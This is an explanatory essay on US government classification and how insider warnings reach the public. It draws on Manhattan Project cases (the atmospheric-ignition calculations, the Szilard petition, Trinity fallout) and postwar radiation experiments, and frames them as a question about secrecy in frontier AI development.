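# Government secrecy and early warning in democracies, from the Manhattan Project to frontier AI

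## How classification works and how a warning reaches the public

A government classifies information by formally marking it as secret on national security grounds and limiting access to people it has approved. The American system covers weapons, intelligence, diplomacy and a good deal of science and technology. Michael Thomas directs the Information Security Oversight Office, the federal office that oversees the system. He wrote in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) that the system had run "largely unchanged for over seventy years".

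Democracies also rely on scientists, employees and journalists, who are often the first to warn the public about a danger. Classification limits what they can say about the information it covers. This old problem now affects frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that in June 2026 President Trump directed several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The effect of such a change depends on what the secrecy rules allow and to whom they apply.

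### Making a secret

Presidents, rather than Congress, write most of these rules. The governing text is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed that December. It still appears to be in force. The Information Security Oversight Office described it as governing in August 2025 and issued binding guidance under it a month later, in *ISOO Notice 2025-01* (2025). In September 2026, Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, still described a system that runs almost exclusively on executive order.

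There are three levels, which differ in the harm an official could reasonably expect from a leak:

| Level | Expected harm to national security |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

An "original" classification is the first decision that information needs protecting. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with a written delegation can make one. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and the subject must fall into one of eight categories, including military plans, intelligence activities, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. If there is significant doubt, the official is supposed to leave the information unclassified. A classified document carries its level, the classifier's identity, a short reason and an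 expiry date. Classification lasts ten years by default and usually 25 at most, but it can last longer for information such as the names of human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

Very few classified documents begin with a decision of that kind. Anyone who copies, extracts or summarises a secret must carry its markings into the new document, and this "derivative" classification needs no special authority. Harper gives the last government-wide counts, from 2017: 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 to one. The oversight office then stopped publishing totals because the agencies' data were so poor. Most people who stamp a document are therefore applying somebody else's judgment, often from a classification guide, an agency's written list of what to mark and at what level. When the Information Security Oversight Office checked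 nine guides from three agencies in fiscal year 2024, it found faults in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying, or left the decision to whoever was using the guide. That is a small sample, but the Pentagon's leadership has similar complaints. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* describes a memo of 5 October 2026 in which the deputy secretary blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and ordered a trial of AI tools to help with classification.

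### What the rules cover and what they forbid

An official can classify information only if the US government owns it, produced it, had it produced, or controls it. A company's private research therefore falls outside the order, whatever its subject and however dangerous the results. The same research done under a government contract can fall inside it, because the company produced it for the government. "Control" is the loosest of these terms, and the order doesn't define it. Nuclear weapons information is the major exception, because a separate statute makes it secret.

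The order also forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to hide violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, prevent embarrassment to a person or agency, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that needs no protection. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

This ban is narrow because it depends on the motive for classifying information. Suppose an agency runs an illegal programme and classifies the files because their release would expose its intelligence sources. On a plain reading, the ban does not cover that decision, even though it hides a crime. Enforcement is also mostly left to the executive branch. People with access who think a marking is wrong are "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and can appeal to a panel of senior officials from six departments and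 offices. An official who classifies improperly can face anything from a reprimand to removal, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

### Who may see a secret

A person needs a security clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know" before seeing classified information. A clearance is a finding that the person is eligible for access. Need-to-know is a judgment by the executive branch that the person requires specific information for a lawful government task, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to everything marked Top Secret. Security officials can divide a programme so that each worker sees only the part that his or her job requires, a practice called compartmentalization.

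Special access programmes restrict access further. A few senior officials can create one when they find that the threat to some information is exceptional and the normal rules are insufficient. The number of people with access must stay "reasonably small", and the agency must review each programme every year. Outside inspection is also more limited, because the agency head can restrict the oversight office's access to the most sensitive programmes to the office's director alone.

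### The steps of a warning

For a warning to do any good, someone has to detect the danger, record it and tell a superior. If that fails, an outsider has to hear the warning and believe it, and someone has to publish it. Then an authority has to respond. Classification affects all seven steps, some much more than others.

Classification makes dangers harder to detect because fewer people are looking for them. Under compartmentalization, an engineer may have one set of test results and a doctor another, and both may miss a pattern because neither is allowed to see the other's results. Outside scientists, who would ordinarily check the work, see none of it. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) includes among the standard criticisms of secrecy that even perfectly virtuous officials may overlook important facts when few people can argue with them.

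A written warning about a classified danger is usually classified too. A memo that summarises classified results is a derivative classification, and its author must give it the longest classification period found among its sources. The rules also cover spoken warnings, since the White House order defines information as any knowledge that a person can communicate. Even unclassified facts can become classified when combined, if the combination reveals something new that meets the standard for classification. Authors are supposed to put classified details in an addendum where practicable so that the rest can be shared, and a careful author can sometimes write a warning that way.

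The rules interfere least when someone warns a superior who has the clearance and the need-to-know. In a special access programme, a more senior official may have neither. The challenge procedure protects people who complain, but it only addresses whether information is marked correctly, so a real danger that is properly classified stays secret. Complaints about the danger itself need another route, such as an inspector general, an official inside an agency who investigates misconduct there and reports to its head and to Congress.

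Warning an outsider is much harder. A government employee or contractor who discloses classified information to an unauthorized person risks suspension, dismissal and loss of access, in addition to any criminal penalties. A narrow emergency exception allows an agency head or designee to share classified information with people who lack clearance when an imminent threat to life requires it. Because the agency makes that decision, the exception doesn't help an employee whose agency disagrees with the warning.

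The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts those that are "in fact properly classified", as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1* quotes the statute. A requester can therefore dispute in court whether a record was properly classified. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, if its existence is classified. It can even classify a record after receiving a request for it, if a senior official takes part and reviews the material document by document.

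An outsider who hears a leaked warning lacks the usual ways of checking it. Colleagues who could corroborate the story face the same penalties as the source, and independent experts cannot examine the data. Officials who know the story is true are still not allowed to confirm it, because a leak does not automatically declassify anything. A source who brings documents is much easier to believe than one who brings only an account, but takes a greater legal risk.

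The order has less control over publication than over any other step. Its sanctions apply to government officers and employees and to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. They do not cover newspapers, so other laws and the Constitution determine whether the state can stop newspapers from publishing or punish them for it. Nondisclosure agreements can require former insiders who want to publish under their own names to submit their manuscripts for government review first.

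Finally, someone with authority has to act, and may need the secret facts declassified before acting in public. Congress can require declassification by law. About two decades after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2022 directed the Director of National Intelligence to "appropriately" declassify information about them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). The Public Interest Declassification Board's *PIDB Submits 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) shows that this advisory board was still pursuing the release of historically significant September 11 records in 2025.

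### Who knew, and how deep the secret was

A warning can fail at any of these points, so "it was secret" is too vague to explain what went wrong. An account of the failure should establish separately whether insiders knew of the danger, whether anyone with the power to act knew, and whether the public knew.

If insiders hadn't noticed the harm, no leaker could have helped. The failure came either from compartments that kept the right expert away or from plain ignorance. If insiders knew but nobody with power did, the warning didn't get far enough up the hierarchy, and a better internal channel might have delivered it. If a president or a congressional committee knew and let the harm continue, more internal reporting would have changed little, and only publicity could have added pressure.

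Secrets also differ in whether outsiders know they exist. Pozen takes this distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who in 1988 applied it to private dealings such as contracts. A shallow secret is one that people know the government is keeping. They might know, for example, that an agency has photographs of detainee abuse, but not have seen them. If the secret is deep, they do not know the photographs exist. People can demand, sue for or vote about a shallow secret, but not a deep one. Deep secrets are hard to reach through records requests because, as Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) points out, it is difficult to ask for something one does not know exists.

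Pozen places government secrets on a scale instead of sorting them into deep and shallow. A secret gets shallower as more people, and more kinds of people, know it exists, as they know more about it, and as they learn of it sooner. To show why the kinds of people matter, he imagines that the CIA is planning to assassinate a foreign prime minister and that only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers would barely change the number of people who know, but the lawyers may well object because their main duty is to enforce the law. A programme known to the other branches of government but not to the public falls somewhere in the middle of the scale.

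How deep a secret is also depends on how one describes it. During the Second World War, everybody assumed that the government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone outside it could have guessed that one of them was atomic. Pozen's test is whether what people knew gave them meaningful notice of what they didn't, which leaves plenty of room for argument in particular cases.

He concludes that deep secrets are much harder to justify than shallow ones. But Jenny-Brooke Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. People may know that a programme exists without knowing that it breaks the law.

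Disclosure lag is the time between a harm, or an official's knowledge of the harm, and the public's knowledge of it. The two starting points can give quite different figures. If a hazard begins in one year, officials recognise it five years later and the public hears of it twenty years after that, the lag is 25 years from the harm and 20 from official knowledge. Only the 20 years can be attributed to officials keeping quiet, though secrecy may have slowed detection during the first five. A short lag does not guarantee a useful warning. If the public learns of an assassination plot the day after the killing, the disclosure comes too late to influence anything, which is why Pozen asks whether disclosure came before or after the policy was settled. Any list of lags can include only secrets that eventually came out, so the deepest ones are missing.

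### The claim and the reply

The claim examined here is that government secrecy would silence the employees, outside researchers and journalists who now raise or report warnings about frontier AI. Classification restricts what each of them can learn or say. Nationalization, meaning state ownership or direct state command of AI development, would be the most obvious way to bring that work within the scope of classification. Government contracts and other legal controls might do part of this without a change of ownership.

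The opposing claim is that secrecy protects real security interests and that internal checks can replace publicity. The central argument for secrecy among those Pozen collects is that it keeps adversaries from learning a state's plans and weaknesses. He adds that officials may deliberate more freely in private, that secrecy protects personal information, and that it can take fewer resources than deciding case by case what to release. Someone who accepts these points can still want dangers examined by cleared inspectors, lawyers and legislators, who could stop a harmful programme without telling an enemy how it works.

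These positions lead to different expectations about past secret programmes. If internal checks work, harms should have ended fairly soon after someone with power learned of them, even if the public never did; otherwise, they should have continued until the public found out.

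## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1946

The Manhattan Project was the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and some people who want a state-run AI programme now cite it as a model. It formally began in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves of the US Army took charge the next month. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs. Carr (2021), a Los Alamos historian, writes in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* that roughly half a million people worked on the project at some point. Warnings from within the project had very different results. Some workers worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, some objected to using it on a city without warning, and some measured radiation falling on people who didn't know about the test.

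### How the army kept the secret

President Roosevelt wanted "absolute secrecy" for the bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the fact that a secret project existed. They were trying to keep what Pozen calls a deep secret.

Compartmentalization kept most of the project's workers ignorant of its purpose. Ted Brown's construction company put 200 men to work on the desert test site, and nobody told Brown or his men what it was for. Even senior people found the rules absurd. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules didn't allow him to talk to himself.

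The press was harder to control, because the wartime Office of Censorship had no power to punish anyone. It circulated lists of topics to avoid and rebuked editors who ignored them. On 28 June 1943 its director, Byron Price, sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017). He asked them not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy or atomic fission, or military uses of radioactive materials, heavy water and cyclotrons. Gizmodo's *Secrets of the Manhattan Project Were Leaked* adds that he also listed elements to avoid, including uranium and plutonium. Some attentive editors must have learned from the request itself that the government was interested in atomic weapons.

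Congress paid for the bomb mostly without knowing it. The army drew the money from broad budget lines, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his colleagues waited until 1944 to brief a handful of congressional leaders. Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that investigated waste in war contracts. When he asked in June 1943 about a huge plant under construction in Washington state, Stimson told him it was part of an important secret, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. Stimson refused another request from him in March 1944. Truman got a full briefing on 25 April 1945, 13 days after he became president.

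### What leaked anyway

Price later called the bomb the "best-kept single secret of the war". History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project* contrasts that claim with Wellerstein's view that the army's work on an atomic super-weapon was something of an "open secret" in Washington. The project's official history records more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorized people and about 100 suspected espionage cases. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014).

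*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) ranks a March 1944 article in the *Cleveland Press* as the worst press leak. Its author, the columnist John Raper, had heard gossip while on holiday in New Mexico and wrote about a "Forbidden City". He named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer, guessed the population at 5,000 to 6,000, and described how workers passed half-finished jobs to one another. He also repeated local talk of huge explosions and of a ray that would stop the engines of German planes. Groves blocked further syndication, and the Office of Censorship stopped a follow-up in *Time*. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

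Germany and Japan seem to have made little use of any of this, which Wellerstein attributes partly to luck. The Soviet Union did much better. Carr counts four spies at Los Alamos and thinks one of them, Oscar Seborer, was probably within earshot of the countdown at the first test. *The atomic bomb* (2026) dates espionage inside the project from roughly 1943, about two years before Truman's briefing, and credits it with speeding up the Soviet programme. Stalin already knew about the weapon when Truman told him at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that America had a new one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, confessed to spying only in January 1950, as *John Ward* (2020) recounts.

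The secrecy worked against Germany, Japan and most of Congress, but failed against the Soviet Union. Senator Truman dropped his inquiry into the project because he respected the secrecy rules, but they didn't stop spies who had already decided to break them.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. That July, he attended a meeting in Berkeley on the physics of the bomb with Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Air is mostly nitrogen, and if a bomb made nitrogen nuclei hot enough to fuse, the energy released might heat the next layer of air and make it fuse too, until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere. Bethe, and later Konopinski, calculated that this could not happen.

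Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a Los Alamos report numbered LA-602. A fire of this kind can spread only if each new region of air gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. The three physicists therefore chose pessimistic numbers:

- Nuclei react every time they collide.
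- Each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, a unit of energy that physicists also use for temperature.
- All of that energy stays where the reaction produced it.

The main energy loss occurs when hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so it escapes instead of heating the surroundings. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature in the report, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter. Just above 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees), the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's reassurance that reaching such temperatures would take bombs far bigger than any under consideration, with a volume above 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, by the report's calculations, collisions between electrons and light would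 drain enough extra energy to stop the reaction.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* finds these arguments convincing but notes that the three physicists left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and the experimental basis poor. Later writers put the risk at about three in a million, a figure the paper doubts because it is hard to see what calculation could have produced it.

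LA-602 came too late to inform the decision to test, which rested on the earlier calculations. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates the report to April 1946 and another archive dates it to August, so it followed the first test by at least nine months. On the eve of the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world, which at first annoyed Groves. The public could not check any of the reasoning until Los Alamos cleared the report for release.

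This is still the project's best evidence that internal checks can work. An insider saw a possible catastrophe and told colleagues who were as qualified as anyone alive to assess it, and they took it seriously. But it was also an easy case, because the question was in their own field, physics, they would have died with everyone else if they had got it wrong, and nobody had an obvious reason to suppress the answer.

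The project's leaders were cavalier about the consent of others. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes how the physicist Arthur Compton approved Fermi's first nuclear reactor, under the stands of a football field at the University of Chicago, without asking the university's president, Robert Hutchins. Compton knew that a runaway reaction in the city would be a disaster. He later explained that Hutchins, thinking of the university's welfare, could only have said no.

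### The scientists who objected to bombing a city without warning

By the summer of 1945, scientists at Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory were asking what the bomb was for now that Germany had surrendered. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes a flurry of activity after Compton told them on 2 June what the Interim Committee, Stimson's advisory group on atomic policy, had concluded. The physicist James Franck led a committee, which included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, that finished a report for Stimson on 11 June. The committee argued for demonstrating the bomb before using it on an inhabited city, predicted a nuclear arms race, and said that keeping the bomb secret in peacetime would be futile.

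The objection received a limited hearing. On 16 June a panel of four senior scientists (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence) advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

Szilard then tried to reach the president. On 4 July he sent a draft petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. He wrote in the cover letter that people condemned Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that scientists on the project would have less excuse for silence. He and 69 others in Chicago signed the final version, Szilard (1945), *A Petition to the President of the United States*, on 17 July. The signers accepted that atomic attacks might be effective and might even become necessary, but they asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing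 them, had refused to surrender.

Another 67 people signed at Oak Ridge, by the Atomic Heritage Foundation's count, but neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. Greg Mitchell writes in *On July 4, 1945* that Groves held it up until the bombs were ready and that Oppenheimer discouraged people from signing. Groves afterwards looked for evidence to punish Szilard. He wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser to ask whether Szilard had passed secrets to the British, but found nothing he could use. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, few of the signers managed to stay in weapons work. Two later lists in the archives sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important", and for many they give the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition's text online, infers that officials drew up the lists for retaliation,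 which is plausible, though the lists don't prove it.

The public waited about eleven months for the Franck Report and, by the usual account, until 1961 for the petition. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the report, asked for its release in January 1946. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which he had helped to found, printed it on 1 May, after the army had required eight changes. Wellerstein (2012) compared the versions in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*. Some changes had a conceivable security purpose. The censors changed "a million times more destructive" to "a thousand", probably because the larger figure hinted at a hydrogen bomb, and removed references to thorium, because Groves was secretly trying to corner the supply. But they also cut purely political passages, such as a warning that introducing the bomb by surprise could wreck the chances of an international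 agreement.

One sentence of the Franck Report was covered with ink and typed x's. In 2014, Wellerstein found an original copy and made out most of it. In that sentence, the Franck Report warned that unannounced use of the bomb would lead other nations to see America as "a nascent Germany". The sentence had been hidden for 69 years, and it is hard to think of any security reason for hiding it.

Secrecy probably did not change the decision by itself, because officials with power had already considered a demonstration and rejected it. Publicity before August would have revealed the bomb to Japan, which is about as strong a reason for secrecy as a government ever has, and Szilard's group did not go to the newspapers. In a Gallup poll in August, 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings, though the war was nearly won and they had not read the dissent. The petition is stronger evidence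 against relying on internal channels, because it had to pass through the officer whose programme it challenged, and he could defeat it by waiting.

### Fallout in New Mexico

The army held the first atomic bomb test, codenamed Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. About three weeks earlier, Oppenheimer had written that nobody outside the army's land would "be measurably exposed" to radiation. Planners still had 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles ready to evacuate people. They had also prepared two false press releases about an explosion at an ammunition dump. The second, for use if people had to leave home for 24 hours, added that the dump had contained gas shells.

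The planners gave up some secrecy for safety. They had scheduled the Trinity test for 4 a.m., when few people would see the flash, but they delayed it until about 5:30 because rain would have brought fallout down in concentrated patches.

Joseph Hoffman, who led the off-site monitors, could order an evacuation. The doctors had set the threshold for evacuation at a peak of 15 roentgens per hour (the roentgen was then the usual unit of radiation exposure). Three hours after the explosion, a monitor recorded 20 roentgens per hour in a canyon about 20 miles from the tower. Hoffman measured 15 roentgens per hour elsewhere. He evacuated nobody, because the high readings seemed to be in uninhabited areas.

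The Ratliffs, a couple with a young grandson, lived in one area, about a mile from the canyon. The army's survey of local residents had missed them. Two doctors found the family the next day and decided "temporarily" against moving them. The doctors' colleagues later noted that rain had probably washed radioactive material into the family's drinking water. Louis Hempelmann, the physician in charge of radiation safety, estimated their exposure at 49.4 roentgens over six weeks. That was below the project's limit of 75 in two weeks, but Carr compares that era's limits with today's limit of about 5 a year for an Energy Department worker.

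Newspapers across the region carried the first cover story on 17 July. The air base's commander told the Associated Press that ammunition had blown up without killing or injuring anyone. The project's claims officer wanted evidence in case of lawsuits, and Hempelmann told the monitors to keep signed handwritten notes for use in court. In December he went back with orders from Washington to buy all the damaged cattle that ranchers wanted to sell, and bought 75 animals from two ranches.

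Officials detected the hazard within hours, recorded it carefully and told their superiors, but nobody warned the family living beside it. Decades later, Hempelmann said of Trinity that "we were just damn lucky". The doctors also had little authority. After the war they kept asking colleagues to stop taking visitors, including children, to the radioactive crater, but the visits continued.

The fallout spread far beyond New Mexico. Kodak found blotches on film packed in cardboard that Trinity debris had contaminated, though this was not widely known until 1949. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (Philippe, Alzner and colleagues, 2023) used weather records and a model of how particles travel, and estimated that fallout reached 46 states within ten days. The estimate does not measure how many people the fallout harmed. The National Cancer Institute concluded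 in 2020 that the doses and the number of resulting cancers were too uncertain for firm estimates.

The government revealed the test after Hiroshima, but some of the research stayed secret for much longer. *The Public Health Crisis Conceptual Model* mentions a Los Alamos report, marked secret, on radioactive contamination across New Mexico. In March 1947, the physicist Frederick Reines estimated in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* how many atomic bombs it would take to contaminate the air on a large scale. Stamps on his report show that reviewers declassified it in 2024.

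### Reports from Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Reporters in Japan soon found people dying of radiation. Wilfred Burchett, an Australian, reached Hiroshima without an official escort, and on 5 September 1945 London's *Daily Express* printed his account of an "atomic plague" killing people whom the blast had not injured. George Weller of the *Chicago Daily News* reached Nagasaki a day later and described the same illness. He submitted his dispatches to General MacArthur's censors in Tokyo, who never released them. After Weller's death, his son found the carbon copies and published them, about sixty years after they were written.

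General Thomas Farrell, Groves's deputy, denied Burchett's story, telling reporters in Tokyo that there was no dangerous lingering radioactivity in Hiroshima. Groves and Oppenheimer took journalists to the Trinity crater on 9 September to help rebut the Japanese claims. The visitors wore protective covers on their shoes and could stay for 30 minutes, because parts of the crater still gave off up to 7 roentgens per hour.

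The denial was partly true but misleading. The Hiroshima bomb exploded high in the air, which reduced local fallout, so Farrell had some basis for his claim about radioactivity on the ground. But the patients Burchett saw had absorbed most of their radiation from the explosion itself, so a reader who took the denial to mean that the bomb did not cause radiation sickness would have been wrong. Burchett's report got out in two days because he avoided the censors, who blocked the story Weller submitted to them.

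### The scientists go public

After Hiroshima made the bomb's existence public, the scientists could openly debate who should control it, though they still could not publish technical secrets. In October 1945 Rabinowitch and the physicist John Simpson published "The Atomic Scientists Speak Up" in *Life* magazine, claiming a moral duty to warn the public and policymakers about nuclear weapons.

The scientists' immediate target was the May–Johnson bill, which the War Department backed. It would have given the armed forces a large role in running atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Scientists formed associations, lobbied Congress and supported a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon that put civilians in charge. Rabinowitch's request to release the Franck Report was part of this campaign. The army officer who forwarded the request noted that most of the report's contents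 were already public, and guessed that the scientists wanted to show they had recognised the political problems before the bombs fell.

The scientists won civilian control of atomic energy when the May–Johnson bill failed and Truman signed McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. They did much worse on secrecy, because the act also created "restricted data", which Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, calls a new and sweeping category of information for the government to regulate. Even so, within a year of being able to speak in public, the scientists had helped to defeat a bill the army wanted, whereas inside the project they hadn't managed to get a petition to the president's desk.

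### Eighty years to compensation

People downwind of Trinity had no such lobby in 1945. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990 for people who fell ill after nuclear tests, but the act covered only certain counties in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. The government said it had too little data on Trinity's fallout to include New Mexico, according to Military Times' *Bad actors use bogus offers to go after payouts to families* (2026). Secrecy may explain part of this delay, but not all of it, since the test had been public knowledge for 45 years. Only the army's own monitors measured fallout in July 1945, and later researchers have had to work with their sparse readings.

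Congress added New Mexico to the compensation program on 4 July 2025, almost 80 years after the test. People who spent at least a year in the state between September 1944 and November 1962 and later developed one of the listed cancers can receive $100,000, according to the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* page. They need not prove that fallout caused the illness, which would be close to impossible. By April 2026 people had filed nearly 9,100 downwinder claims and the department had approved nearly 1,200, according to KRWG's *New Mexicans receive first $100K payments under radiation exposure law* (2026). In November the Justice Department (2026) announced that awards to all newly eligible people, including groups such as uranium workers, had passed $1 billion. The deadline for claims is 31 December 2027. Members of Congress said in July 2026 that they would seek to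 extend the program by 15 years and cover more illnesses, according to KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026).

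## Radiation experiments and fallout, 1945 to 1995

A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the bomb programme from the army on 1 January 1947. Over the next few decades, hospital patients, uranium miners and the neighbours of weapons plants faced risks that officials understood much better than they did. Much of what the public now knows about this comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton appointed in 1994 and allowed to read files that were still secret.

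### The plutonium patients

By 1944 the Manhattan Project was preparing to make plutonium by the kilogram, but its doctors had no way to tell how much a worker had absorbed. They hoped to calculate this from the amount in his urine and faeces, so that they could take him off the job before he passed the safe limit. That required knowing what fraction of a known dose the human body excretes. In *The Human Plutonium Injection Experiments*, which Los Alamos published in its own journal in 1995, Moss and Eckhardt call the method essential for protecting the people who handled plutonium.

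Between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium. They injected another eleven with polonium or uranium. Nobody expected any of these patients to benefit. Five decades later ACHRE pieced together what the plutonium patients had probably heard:

| Hospital | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | A doctor who claimed to have injected the only patient, a Mr Cade, reported that nobody had obtained his consent. |
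| University of Chicago | An investigator recalled telling patients that the substance would not necessarily benefit them but might help others. |
| University of California, San Francisco | By a second-hand account, doctors described a new substance similar to some that controlled growth. A 1946 letter suggests that they told some patients nothing. |
| Rochester, New York | The patients neither knew about the experiment nor consented to it. |

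Even the Chicago wording was misleading, since "not necessarily" implies some chance of a benefit. The main danger was cancer ten or twenty years later, and the doctors partly addressed this risk by choosing patients they expected to die sooner. This seems to have worked in Chicago, but elsewhere some patients lived far longer than ten years, and a few turned out not to have the illness their doctors had diagnosed. The committee could not establish whether plutonium had physically harmed any particular patient. It called the experiments unethical because the doctors had used and deceived people, though one member did not accept this reading of the patchy evidence.

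### The 1947 decision to keep the files secret

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the Chicago patients because he thought it contained nothing that the rules protected. An AEC declassification officer overruled him on 28 February 1947, for reasons that had nothing to do with a foreign enemy. According to a file that ACHRE found at Oak Ridge, the officer objected that the report did not state that the patients had consented, that its "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public, and that without the right legal papers the government was open to a "devastating lawsuit". Major Brundage, the head of the AEC's medical division, agreed in March. He added that researchers outside the commission had no need of the report because they couldn't get plutonium.

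The objection soon became general policy. On 17 April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood sent a memorandum headed "Medical Experiments on Humans" to H. A. Fidler, who ran declassification. In a passage that Deseret News printed after the committee released it, Haywood told staff to withhold any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to classify such papers as secret. By May, Fidler's section was applying the instruction even to routine checks on plant workers, according to ACHRE's notes on the correspondence. Another colonel then said it covered only experiments in which somebody had deliberately put material into a human body. In April 1949, public relations and insurance officials were still reviewing medical reports before release.

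Scientists inside the nuclear program objected to keeping the plutonium reports secret. In July 1947 the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory reported that the laboratory's biology and health directors believed releasing them would not harm the national interest. The Atomic Energy Commission refused to release them because the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

Leaders of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also tried to prevent a repetition of the plutonium injections. In letters of April and November 1947, the general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that experiments offer the patient some hope of benefit and that doctors document the patient's agreement. Internal review had found the problem and produced a sensible rule within months. But the AEC barely circulated the rule among its researchers, and it used the same conditions to decide which older experiments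 it could declassify. Seventeen of the eighteen injections predated the letters and met neither condition, so the AEC kept the reports secret and did not tell the patients that nobody had asked for their consent.

The rule didn't prevent similar experiments either. Between 1953 and 1957, doctors in an experiment run by Massachusetts General Hospital and Oak Ridge National Laboratory injected eleven terminally ill patients with uranium. One patient was an unconscious accident victim who was never identified.

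ACHRE allows that some officials may have sincerely equated bad publicity with a threat to national security. That would explain their conduct, but by that reasoning an agency could classify almost anything embarrassing. A 1951 presidential order limited classification to national security, but according to ACHRE, officials still cited bad publicity in the early 1970s as a reason to withhold details of the injections.

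Some results of the experiment appeared in scientific journals in the early 1950s, without the patients' names. Wright Langham of Los Alamos and the Rochester doctors wrote a fuller report in 1950. It became the basis for plutonium safety procedures, but the AEC kept it from the public until 1971. Specialists could therefore learn something about an experiment that its own subjects knew nothing about. In 1973 the AEC arranged follow-up studies of two survivors without telling them the purpose. Officials also misled relatives of dead patients, and the doctor of a survivor named Elmer Allen, by saying that the studies concerned past medical treatment.

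### The Green Run

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the US Air Force wanted to estimate how much plutonium the Soviets were making. Plutonium plants give off radioactive gases, which an aircraft might detect. Air Force crews had already practised tracking these gases over Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington state that Senator Truman had asked about in 1943. They lost the trail within two miles because Hanford cleaned its exhaust so thoroughly. At a meeting in October, the Air Force, the AEC and General Electric, which ran the plant, agreed to make the exhaust more radioactive.

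On the night of 2–3 December 1949, operators dissolved uranium fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more, without the scrubbers that normally removed about 90 per cent of the radioactive iodine. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so this "green" fuel still contained a great deal of it. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a fact sheet from GAO, Congress's investigative office, gives the recorded release as about 7,800 curies (a unit of radioactivity), roughly twice the forecast. A later recalculation put it at 11,000. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which people left their homes, released about 15 curies, according to the National Park Service.

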